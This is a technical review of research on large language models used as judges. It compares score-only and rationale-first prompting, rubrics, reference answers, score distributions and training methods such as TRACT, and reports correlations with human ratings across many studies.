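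The probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own score did in seven of eight comparisons. The judge's score agreed more closely only for Gemma 3 on consistency. For Gemma 3 on coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.500 for the judge's score and 0.681 for the probe. On fluency, the judges' scores agreed with the experts less than expected by chance (alpha was −0.419 for Gemma 3 and −0.106 for Qwen 3.5), while the probes reached 0.558 and 0.600.

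The probe has an unfair advantage over the judge because only the probe learned from expert ratings. Haldar and colleagues therefore fitted a second probe to the judge's output alone, which closed only part of the gap. Their rubric may also partly explain the fluency result, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. They tested only one prompt format, so they don't show that asking for reasons would recover the missing information.

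Researchers could use the same method to test whether asking for an explanation changes the model's assessment or only improves how it reports that assessment. They could train one probe on activations under a score-only prompt and another on activations under a score-first prompt, which asks for an explanation after the score. If the request only improves the reporting, the two probes should predict human ratings equally well, even though the printed scores differ. If it changes the assessment, the score-first probe should also predict human ratings better.

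A cruder comparison from 2024 also suggests that prompted scores can leave information out. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared prompted scores with perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid \text{task}, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $w_1, \ldots, w_N$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. Computing perplexity doesn't require a judging prompt, because the model only has to process the text.

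On writing-quality criteria, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. For fluency alone, the correlations were 0.43 and about 0.31. The 0.51 average warrants some caution because it includes a correlation of exactly 1.000 for harmlessness, which is hard to believe unless very few items had a harmlessness rating (any two points lie on a straight line).

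Perplexity did much worse where the judge has to understand the task. On Topical-Chat, its correlation with human ratings was 0.189, while every kind of prompt exceeded 0.42. On a collection of reasoning problems, it was 0.159, compared with 0.294 to 0.392 for the prompts. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so it can miss errors in fluent writing, such as the football summary that confuses Merson with Townsend.

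Every prompt that Murugadoss and colleagues used asked for a score alone. They varied how much detail the prompt gave about the criterion, which is why people sometimes count this comparison as evidence about reasoning. But the results don't show whether perplexity would also beat a judge that writes a rationale. The models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, are also now old.

### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran a much broader test of 11 models on a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. It contains more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets with human annotations, covering tasks from translation and summarisation to recipes and toxic language. The standard prompt listed the allowed answers and told the judge not to explain.

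For nine of the models, they also ran a rationale-first prompt, a chain-of-thought version that ended with "Let's think step by step" and allowed up to 1,000 tokens before the answer. It improved agreement for some models on some datasets, but not consistently.

Fifteen of the sets of annotations are graded ratings and not categories. Averaging the Spearman correlations that Bavaresco and colleagues published for these gives:

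| Judge | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Command R | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Starling 7B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Asking for reasons brought three judges' scores closer to human ratings, moved five further away and left one unchanged. None of the four judges that did best with the standard prompt improved. Starling's large gain may have little to do with better judgment. Only about 70% of its answers to the standard prompt were valid, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, so producing more valid answers would by itself have raised its correlation with human ratings.

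Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. When GPT-4o was asked for reasons, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.45 on SummEval but fell from 0.78 to 0.67 on recipes. SummEval was the only one of the 15 datasets where the correlation improved, and even that gain is uncertain because 13% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard prompt there were invalid.

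The most direct comparison with Chiang and Lee is on the two datasets both teams used, SummEval and Topical-Chat. On SummEval, chain-of-thought helped four of the nine judges and hurt five. On Topical-Chat's graded criteria, it helped three and hurt five. The Topical-Chat figures are noisy, since JUDGE-BENCH includes only 60 items from that dataset and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. SummEval has 1,600 items, so noise is unlikely to explain the mixed results there.

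Bavaresco and colleagues took a single greedy answer for each item, while Chiang and Lee averaged 20 samples, and this difference might matter. With one answer, the score depends on one rationale, so a mistake in it directly affects the score. With 20 samples, mistakes in individual rationales can partly cancel out. JUDGE-BENCH therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging over many rationales. It does show that a developer who adds "think step by step" to a prompt and calls the judge once should not expect better agreement with human ratings.

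### Evidence from newer judges

Advice on asking judges for explanations has diverged from practice since 2023. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) still presents as a general finding that scores without explanations are suboptimal and that explanations consistently improve correlation with human judgments. But *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instructed 17 open-weight judges to return only one number when rating SummEval summaries.

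Few experiments on newer judges compare the formats directly, and those that do give little support to the general advice. A rationale-first prompt lowered Qwen2.5-14B's correlation in Sun and colleagues' test. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that rated text continuations from 0 to 2 did better with a score-first prompt. Putting the score first also cut its output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10, because the experimenters needed only the score. Neither experiment included an unrestricted prompt, so neither repeats the full 2023 comparison.

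There is slightly more evidence on Chiang and Lee's other claim, that asking for reasons makes a judge less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made trivial changes to Topical-Chat prompts, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They used a statistical model to estimate the quality of each reply, then measured how much the spread of quality within each score level varied between versions of the prompt, with less variation meaning a more stable judge.

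Choi and colleagues write that adding chain-of-thought to a detailed prompt further improved stability, but across their seven judges and five criteria, it did so in only 12 of 35 cases. Stability stayed the same in one case and got worse in 22. It improved on four of five criteria for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, and got worse on all five for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, the variation roughly doubled. These figures measure stability, not agreement with people, but they suggest that the robustness Chiang and Lee found in gpt-3.5-turbo also depends on the judge.

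## How rubrics, reference answers and prescribed steps change the value of a rationale

The evidence may conflict partly because some prompts describe a good answer in more detail than others. A judge told only to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5 must work out what separates a 2 from a 4, and it can do that while writing a rationale. If this is the main benefit, a rationale should add little when the prompt already contains a rubric (written criteria and score descriptions) or a reference answer (a model solution to compare against).

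### GPT-4o with and without a rubric

Yamauchi and colleagues tested this idea most directly. They had GPT-4o score answers from BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, including reasoning, tool use and instruction following. The benchmark has detailed hand-written criteria, and the full prompt contained these and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The researchers removed the criteria, the reference answer or both, and ran every version with and without a rationale before the score.

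In the table, each correlation compares human scores with the mean of five sampled scores, and each alpha measures repeatability across the five.

| Prompt contains | Correlation, direct | Correlation, rationale-first | Alpha, direct | Alpha, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Reference only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
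| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.833 | 0.896 |

The rationale raised the correlation when the prompt left out the criteria, and raised it most when the prompt also left out the reference answer. When the prompt included the criteria, the rationale changed the correlation by 0.003 or less. These results would make sense if GPT-4o used the rationale to work out the missing criteria.

But the rationale was a poor substitute for a rubric. Adding a rationale to the barest direct-scoring prompt raised the correlation by 0.065, while adding the criteria raised it by 0.219, so a developer with time for only one of the two is better off writing the rubric.

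The rubric may not need to be long. In a further test, Yamauchi and colleagues removed some of the five score descriptions. Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation with human scores, though describing all five did almost as well.

They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but only with a rationale. Its correlation fell from 0.641 with the full prompt to 0.346 with neither criteria nor reference. This drop was larger than GPT-4o's, so writing reasons did even less to make up for the missing guidance. Because Llama has no direct-scoring result, the finding that a rationale adds nothing to a full rubric rests on one judge.

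### One score or the mean of five

How the scores are combined also affects how useful a rationale looks. Yamauchi and colleagues compared the mean of five sampled scores with a single greedy score. Subtracting their direct-scoring correlations from their rationale-first ones gives the gain from a rationale under each method:

| Missing from the prompt | Gain with one greedy score | Gain with the mean of five |
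|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reference | 0.002 | −0.003 |
| Criteria | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| Both | 0.088 | 0.065 |

When only the criteria were missing, averaging removed about two-thirds of the rationale's advantage because it improved direct scoring more (from 0.507 to 0.570) than rationale-first scoring (from 0.571 to 0.591). This happened even though averaging lets mistakes in individual rationales cancel out, which could have favored rationale-first scoring. In this experiment, averaging repeated direct scores gave some of the same improvement as adding a rationale to a single score.

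With the full prompt, averaging several scores improved the correlation more than asking for a rationale. A single greedy score had a correlation of 0.636 without a rationale and 0.635 with one, while averaging five direct scores raised it to 0.664. Taking the median of the five gave 0.651, and the majority vote gave 0.643. Unlike the median and the majority vote, the mean can fall between 4 and 5 when the judge's scores are split between them. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend averaging direct scores, partly because five direct scores take only a few output tokens and five rationales take hundreds.

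### When the reference answer matters more

Results on EvalBiasBench, the study's other benchmark, complicate the idea that a rationale mainly supplies criteria. The benchmark pairs correct answers with biased ones, which tend to get higher scores than they deserve. Yamauchi and colleagues measured only repeatability on this benchmark.

Removing the criteria left the alpha for direct scoring almost unchanged (0.856, against 0.855 with the full prompt). Removing the reference answer lowered the alpha for direct scoring to 0.647, while the alpha for rationale-first scoring stayed at 0.869. With both removed, the alpha was 0.650 for direct scoring and 0.811 for rationale-first scoring.

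On this benchmark, the rationale seems to have substituted for the reference answer. This makes sense if the judge has to work out the correct answer before it can find the error in a plausible wrong one. The criteria may have mattered less because GPT-4o wrote them itself, so they perhaps added little that it would not have applied anyway.

A high alpha doesn't mean the judge detected the biased answers, since it could be misled in the same way on every run. Alpha also depends on how much the judge's scores differ between answers. If direct scoring without a reference gave nearly every answer a 4 or a 5, alpha would fall even if each answer's score varied no more between runs.

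Without a rubric, a rationale can supply only the criteria that the judge can guess. *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring* tested GPT models on 1,650 student responses and found no significant change in accuracy (about 0.60) when the prompt asked for reasoning but contained neither the question nor the rubric. Accuracy did improve when the prompt asked for reasoning and included both. A teacher's rubric may reward points that a model would not think of, and reasoning alone would miss these. However, the study did not test the rubric without reasoning, so the rubric alone might have produced the whole gain.

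### Telling the judge what to compare

The instruction "Explain your score" lets the judge write about anything. A prompt can instead prescribe the steps of the analysis, such as checking the answer against each line of the rubric. Several studies of grading suggest that this works better.

Chen and Wan had GPT-3.5 grade written answers to a conceptual physics question. When the prompt told the model to compare each answer explicitly with a detailed, well-explained rubric before grading, accuracy was 20% to 30% higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought. Some of the gain may come from the rubric's explanation rather than the comparison step.

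*Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) similarly found that, on one physics question, grades from a simple chain-of-thought prompt fluctuated much more between runs than grades from a prompt that prescribed a detailed comparison with the rubric. Adding text to the rubric sometimes made grading worse when a simple rubric already worked well. Explanations that targeted errors the model had actually made helped significantly, while those a human expert wrote without seeing the errors helped very little.

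The same contrast appears in competition mathematics. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested five models on two sets of human-graded solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Unconstrained chain-of-thought often made the grades less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Deliberately structured reasoning restored agreement with human grades and often raised it above the level reached without chain-of-thought. This pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

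The most dependable method in the study was a single prompt that told the judge to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models, and first on three of them. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and a debate between models, consistently did worse than simpler ones. These rankings do not show how large the advantage was, and some of the benefit may come from having the reference rather than from the instruction to compare.

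Grading a proof without a reference is hard. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which describes IMO-GradingBench, gave models only the problem and a proposed proof, and Gemini Deep Think graded 50.2% of the proofs correctly. An automatic grader that also received reference solutions and grading guidelines had much better results, but these were correlations of scores aggregated over 30 problems. Aggregation smooths out errors on individual proofs, so the difference cannot be credited entirely to the extra material.

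*Mixture of Graders* (ICML 2026) tested 13 grading strategies on the same two benchmarks. Comparison with a reference was the best strategy on average, but for 76% of problems another strategy was best in hindsight. This is weaker evidence against comparison than it seems, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, any one of them would fail to come first on about 92% of problems. Still, the best strategy does depend partly on the problem, since a small model trained to choose a strategy based on the problem and its reference answer reduced the squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy.

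The evidence that more structure improves grading is mixed. RAND, an American research organisation, found that giving the judge one whole rubric reduced grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points, and that splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when grading in a single step, reliably flagged incorrect proofs but did poorly at awarding partial credit. It proposes a multi-step grader that first derives a rubric for each problem from reference solutions. This proposal may conflict less with *Rethinking LLM Judges* than it seems to, because the extra steps give the judge specific marking criteria, whereas a debate only produces more argument.

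A rubric can also mislead a judge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the team behind MathArena, a platform for evaluating models on mathematics, reports that small phrasing problems in the team's rubrics often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with human grades. The team had significantly revised most of these rubrics by hand before grading began.

### Turning rationales into better guidelines

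If rationales help by supplying missing criteria, it should be possible to extract the criteria from some good rationales and put them into the prompt permanently. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Through the Judge's Eyes*. Hardly any dataset records the reasoning behind its human ratings, so they had models infer it.

The method starts with texts that people have already rated and the guidelines they used. A reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b) receives the guidelines and a text, and writes 16 separate analyses, each ending in a rating. The researchers keep the first analysis whose rating matches the human one and call it an inferred thinking trace. They then use the traces to rewrite both parts of the guidelines:

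- For the instructions, a model reads ten traces for each rating level and summarises their common reasoning as a step-by-step procedure.
- For the rubric, a model extracts short critiques from 50 traces for each rating level. Software groups similar critiques and picks the most typical of each group, and a model writes new score descriptions from these.

For story complexity, the original guidelines described a score of 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new description adds that the elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Under the new instructions, the rater identifies characters, events and themes before judging how well they fit together.

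Four judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1) applied the old and new guidelines to eight rating tasks, covering stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. The averages were:

| Guidelines | Kendall's $\tau$ with human ratings | Mean squared error | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.316 | 2.025 | 0.580 |
| Rewritten from DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.361 | 1.645 | 0.621 |
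| Rewritten from gpt-oss-120b traces | 0.341 | 1.777 | 0.607 |

The last column is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the judges agree perfectly. With the DeepSeek-R1 traces, $\tau$ rose on all eight tasks, but the rise was statistically significant on only three. With the gpt-oss-120b traces, $\tau$ fell for story complexity.

Whether the new rubric or the new instructions helped more depended on what the original guidelines lacked. For the factual consistency of summaries, the new rubric raised $\tau$ from 0.166 to 0.185, while the new instructions had almost no effect. For the correctness of chatbot replies, the new instructions raised $\tau$ from 0.354 to 0.374, while the new rubric raised it only to 0.359.

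At least some of these judges were already writing out their reasoning. In one published example, Claude and DeepSeek analysed a story that people had rated 2. The original guidelines were vague, and each judge applied its own idea of complexity in its rationale. Claude dismissed the story as disconnected fragments and gave it a 1, while DeepSeek took its surreal, disjointed passages as a sign of complexity and gave it a 3. With the new guidelines, both listed the story's elements first, found them underdeveloped and gave it a 2.

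The improved agreement doesn't show that the models recovered how people think. The filter is weak because a model guessing at random on a five-point scale would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. Zhang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the right rating does not guarantee human-like reasoning. A variant that showed the model the human rating and asked it to justify that rating also improved agreement, so guidelines can be useful without recovering the original thought process.

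The human ratings are probably essential, though. They bring in information about what people reward, which a judge reasoning alone does not have.

An experiment that left out human ratings had a different result. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply a rubric and identified the clauses on which they disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human ratings. On SummEval, agreement between the judges rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, but the Kendall's $\tau$ between their average score and the experts' did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). Rewriting an equal number of other clauses hardly affected agreement between the judges, so the increase came from targeting the disputed ones. Claude had chosen one reading of each ambiguous clause without knowing which reading the experts had used.

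Han and Kim also replaced SummEval's original guidelines with the G-Eval prompts, which contain a generic checklist of evaluation steps. Agreement with the experts again did not change detectably, and agreement between the judges fell slightly.

### The HealthBench grader

One comparison in the same study seems to count against writing reasons first. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, judges give a yes-or-no verdict, rather than a numeric score, on whether a response meets a criterion written by physicians. With HealthBench's official grader prompt, the judge writes an explanation and then the verdict. With Han and Kim's plain prompt, which contained the physicians' guideline, the judge gave only the verdict.

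They measured agreement with macro F1. For the verdict "met", let precision $P$ be the share of the judges' "met" verdicts that physicians share, and recall $R$ the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judges also reach. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average of this value and the corresponding one for "not met". The average gives both verdicts equal weight even if one is much more common.

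By majority verdict of the five judges, the plain prompt scored 0.681 and the official prompt 0.619. On items scored under both prompts, the difference was 0.062 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088). Han and Kim had not planned this comparison and did not adjust it for the number of comparisons they made, but the interval is well above zero.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that physicians score 0.672 when each is compared with the others who graded the same response. The official prompt can do better than 0.619, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 with it in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), close to the 0.709 that HealthBench's developers reported. Those figures count every physician's grade separately, whereas Han and Kim used the physicians' majority verdict and dropped ties, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a majority verdict should normally be easier to match than individual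 grades, which makes 0.619 look surprisingly low.

The two prompts differ in more than the explanation. The official prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints in full, requires the judge to answer "false" unless the response meets every part of a multi-part criterion. It has an exception for lists that begin with "such as" or "including", and a special rule for criteria that describe something undesirable. It also contains three worked examples, and the correct verdict in each is "false". Any of these could push a judge towards "not met", whether or not it writes an explanation.

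The rule about undesirable criteria addresses a real source of confusion. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim tested a response made up entirely of questions against a criterion that is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5, using the official format, correctly explained that the response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake without giving an explanation, so the explanation can't be the only cause.

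Haiku may not have written its explanation before its verdict. Han and Kim say it did, but in the replies they print, the verdict field comes first. Software may have sorted the fields alphabetically afterwards. If not, Haiku was in effect using a score-first format.

The plain prompt also did not rule out hidden reasoning, since Claude Opus 5.5 ran with adaptive thinking on and GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning effort. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would need to turn off hidden reasoning where possible, keep every rule and example in the official prompt, swap only the explanation and verdict fields, and check the raw output to confirm that the judges wrote those fields in the requested order.

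## How a rationale narrows the range of scores a judge considers

Before a judge writes a rationale, it may give substantial probability to three or four scores. Afterward, it usually puts nearly all the probability on one. A single rationale can't show whether the judge's reasoning justified this added certainty or whether another rationale would have led it just as firmly to a different score.

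### From token probabilities to a score

To read a score distribution from token probabilities, the software has to allow for several tokens that stand for the same score, such as a 4 with and without a space before it. Let $q(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ and $V_k$ the set of tokens that stand for score $k$. The probability of score $k$ is then

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{v \in V_k} q(v)}{\sum_j \sum_{v \in V_j} q(v)}$$

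*Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the same formula for yes-or-no verdicts. If the denominator is far below 1, the judge was probably about to write something other than a score, and the distribution may mean little. Some models write 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, so software that reads only the first token will record a 10, the best score, as a 1, the worst.

Suppose a judge scores two answers and gives these probabilities:

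| Answer | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

Greedy decoding gives both answers a 4, so they tie, but A has the higher mean score. Taking only the most likely score loses information, which *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies as a main source of inconsistency between a judge's scores and its comparisons of answers.

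The mean also has theoretical support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the best prediction of a target score, by either squared error or Pearson's correlation, is the average target score for items with that text and rationale. The software instead computes an average from the judge's own probabilities, which matches only if those probabilities are well calibrated. The proof also assumes that the rationale adds no information about the target beyond what is in the text. A perfect predictor could then ignore the rationale, so writing one can help only because real judges are imperfect.

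### What the mean gains in practice

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two ways of reading a score with four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. It used two datasets, RewardBench and MT-Bench, in which each item has a preferred and a dispreferred answer. In the pointwise setting, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 9 and earned a full point if the preferred answer scored higher, or half a point for a tie. The results are therefore accuracies at choosing between two answers.

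The mean beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, including some with both answers in the prompt. Ties account for most of the advantage in pointwise scoring. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers without a rationale, the most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the preferred answer on about 72% of those pairs. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties with the mean should add almost four percentage points to accuracy, and the gain was four (from 84.0% to 88.0%). Rounding the mean to a whole number, which turns both 3.7 and 4.1 into 4, cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 85.2%.

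A finer scale did not help GPT-4o. When Wang and colleagues let the judges score from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often (in 20% of pairs), and its accuracy using those scores fell to 81.7%. Models may favour a few round numbers and leave most of the extra scores unused.

They also tried other ways of comparing two distributions. One lowers each mean by an amount that depends on how far the distribution extends below it, which penalises answers to which the judge gives some probability of a low score. Another subtracts the probability that B beats A from the probability that A beats B. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, all the methods that kept fractional differences scored between 87.8% and 88.4%, so the choice between them hardly mattered. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scoring from the distribution usually outperforms using a single decoded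 score. G-Eval's weighting is an exception, since it slightly lowered GPT-4's Kendall's $\tau$.

### Where the doubt goes

A judge that writes a rationale can be unsure in two places: about the score once the rationale is written, and about which rationale to write. Let $S$ be the score and $R$ the rationale. Write $m(R)$ for the mean score after a particular rationale and $\mu$ for the mean over all rationales. The distance between a score and the overall mean splits into two parts:

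$$S - \mu = \big(S - m(R)\big) + \big(m(R) - \mu\big)$$

Square both sides and average over all the rationales and scores the judge might produce. For any fixed rationale, the first part averages zero, so the product of the two parts also averages zero and drops out. This leaves the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(S \mid R)\big]}_{\text{within rationales}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]\big)}_{\text{between rationales}}$$

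The total spread of scores is the average spread within each rationale plus the spread between rationales. A single call produces one rationale, so it shows only the spread within that rationale.

For answer A, the total variance is 0.49. If rationales had no influence, the probabilities of scores 3, 4 and 5 would stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after every rationale, and all of the variance would lie within rationales. If each rationale led to only one score, with 20% leading to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, all of the variance would lie between rationales. Each call would then put all its probability on one score, but scores would vary across calls as much as before.

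The total may change when the prompt changes. The judge might identify the same mistake in answer A in every rationale and give it a 3 each time. Both terms would then be zero because the rationales had resolved the uncertainty about the score. Only repeated runs can distinguish this case from one in which the rationales disagree, because a single call would look the same in both.

For the same reason, when a judge gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.99 after writing a rationale, 0.99 is the probability that this particular rationale ends with a 4. It does not mean that the judge is 99% sure the answer deserves a 4.

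### How many rationales it takes to separate two answers

Suppose each rationale settles on one score and the rationales reproduce the proportions in the table for A and B. The variance is 0.49 for A and 0.41 for B. After $n$ rationales for each answer, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 + 0.41}{n}}$$

The means differ by 0.4, which is two standard errors when the standard error is 0.2. This gives $n = 22.5$, so the judge needs about 23 rationales per answer, or 46 in all. A score-only judge with readable probabilities gives means of 4.1 and 3.7 after one call per answer.

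With fewer rationales, the ranking is often wrong or undecided:

| Rationales per answer | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 5 | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 23 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

If each rationale left some doubt about the score, the experimenter could use fewer rationales per answer by recording the mean of the judge's score distribution after each one instead of the digit the judge prints. This removes the variance within rationales from the error. If half of the variance lay within rationales, 12 rationales per answer would be enough.

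The rationales could also improve the judgment. The calculation assumes that they leave the average scores at 4.1 and 3.7, and so bring no benefit. If writing reasons widened the gap to 0.8 without increasing the spread of scores, six rationales per answer would be enough. But if the judge scores A higher for a bad reason, more rationales will only make the wrong ranking more certain.

### Four judges with and without a rationale

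Wang and colleagues also ran every test with a prompt that asked for a brief explanation before the judgment. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the score distribution. For pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the rationale reduced GPT-4o's standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original scale of 1 to 9. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. They published standard deviations for these two judges only, and the rationale reduced them in every setting.

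The pointwise accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Judge | Most likely score, with rationale | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with rationale | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Dropping the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when Wang and colleagues used the mean of the score distribution, but by only 1.4 when they used the most likely score. This difference would be expected if the rationale destroys information in the distribution, because taking only the most likely score discards most of that information anyway.

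The mean did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases across both datasets, counting prompts in which the judge scored two answers together. The harm from a rationale is much clearer for the small models than for GPT-4o. In pointwise scoring, GPT-4o did better without a rationale on only two of four RewardBench categories, and it did slightly worse without one on MT-Bench.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm in the smaller models to the narrowing itself, as the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. Their results suggest that narrowing is only part of the explanation. The rationale narrowed GPT-4o's score distribution by more than 60% and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, while it narrowed Llama's by about 40% and lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points. A plausible reason is that GPT-4o's rationales point to the right score more often than a small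 model's do, so committing to one does less damage.

The result mostly reverses when the judge names the better of two answers and gives no scores. A rationale then helped the three smaller models on both MT-Bench and RewardBench, but it helped GPT-4o only on MT-Bench. Without a rationale, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The rationale still narrowed the distribution in this setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in one prompt is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information. The judge depended much less on the rationale when it scored both answers in the same prompt, possibly because scoring each answer serves as an intermediate step.

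Wang and colleagues greedily decoded one rationale for each judgment, so they compared the score-only mean with $m(R)$ for a single $R$, not with the average of $m(R)$ over many rationales. Their results are good evidence against writing one rationale and then reading the probabilities. The experiment did not test whether averaging over 20 rationales, as Chiang and Lee did in 2023, would beat a single score-only call, or how much more compute it would take.

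They also did not measure the spread between rationales. If GPT-4o's total score variance were the same with and without a rationale, about 86% of it would have to come from differences between rationales. But the total may have been smaller with a rationale.

Newer models show the same narrowing when they reason before answering. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) examined three models that rated videos on a five-point scale. With thinking enabled, the models concentrated nearly all of the probability they assigned to the five scores on a single score. With minimal thinking or none, they spread it more widely.

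### Training a judge to reason and give a number

Standard training treats scores as unrelated labels. Suppose the correct score is 1, and one judge splits its probability equally between 1 and 2, while another splits it equally between 1 and 5. The usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(\text{correct score})$, is 0.69 for both. But their mean scores are 1.5 and 3, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 4.

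An earlier method called RAFT trains on the squared error of the mean score, but without a rationale. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added the rationale. Their judge writes a rationale $r$ about the item $x$, and the software then computes the mean score, $\hat{s}(x, r)$, from the probabilities that follow it. With $s^*$ as the correct score, the training loss is

$$\lambda\,\big(\hat{s}(x, r) - s^*\big)^2 - \log p(r, s^* \mid x)$$

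The first term makes the mean score accurate, and the second trains the judge to write the rationale and score as text. Training on the first term alone in a later stage damaged the rationales, and some became very long or failed to end properly.

TRACT trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns from rationales that GPT-4 wrote. It then writes its own rationale for every training item. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the original model trains on these rationales, paired with the original scores.

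The second stage is needed because a judge in use has to score from its own rationales. After the first stage, the model's typical error on the training data was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 when it read its own. It had learned to extract scores from GPT-4's writing. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 points with either the training rationales or newly written ones.

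These are the average Pearson correlations over four test sets for judges trained from Mistral-7B:

| Training loss | Rationale | Score used | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | Printed digit | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Printed digit | 0.557 |
| RAFT | No | Mean | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Yes | Mean | 0.556 |
| TRACT | Yes | Mean | 0.650 |

A rationale added 0.069 under the standard loss but only 0.027 under a numeric loss. Without a rationale, changing the loss and taking the mean added 0.135. The rationale helped most on MT-Bench (0.483 to 0.555) and not at all on Feedback Bench, where both judges reached about 0.93. A judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales did worse than one that wrote no rationales.

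GPT-4 generated both the training scores and the Feedback Bench scores, so the 0.93 measures how well a small model can imitate GPT-4, not how well it agrees with people.

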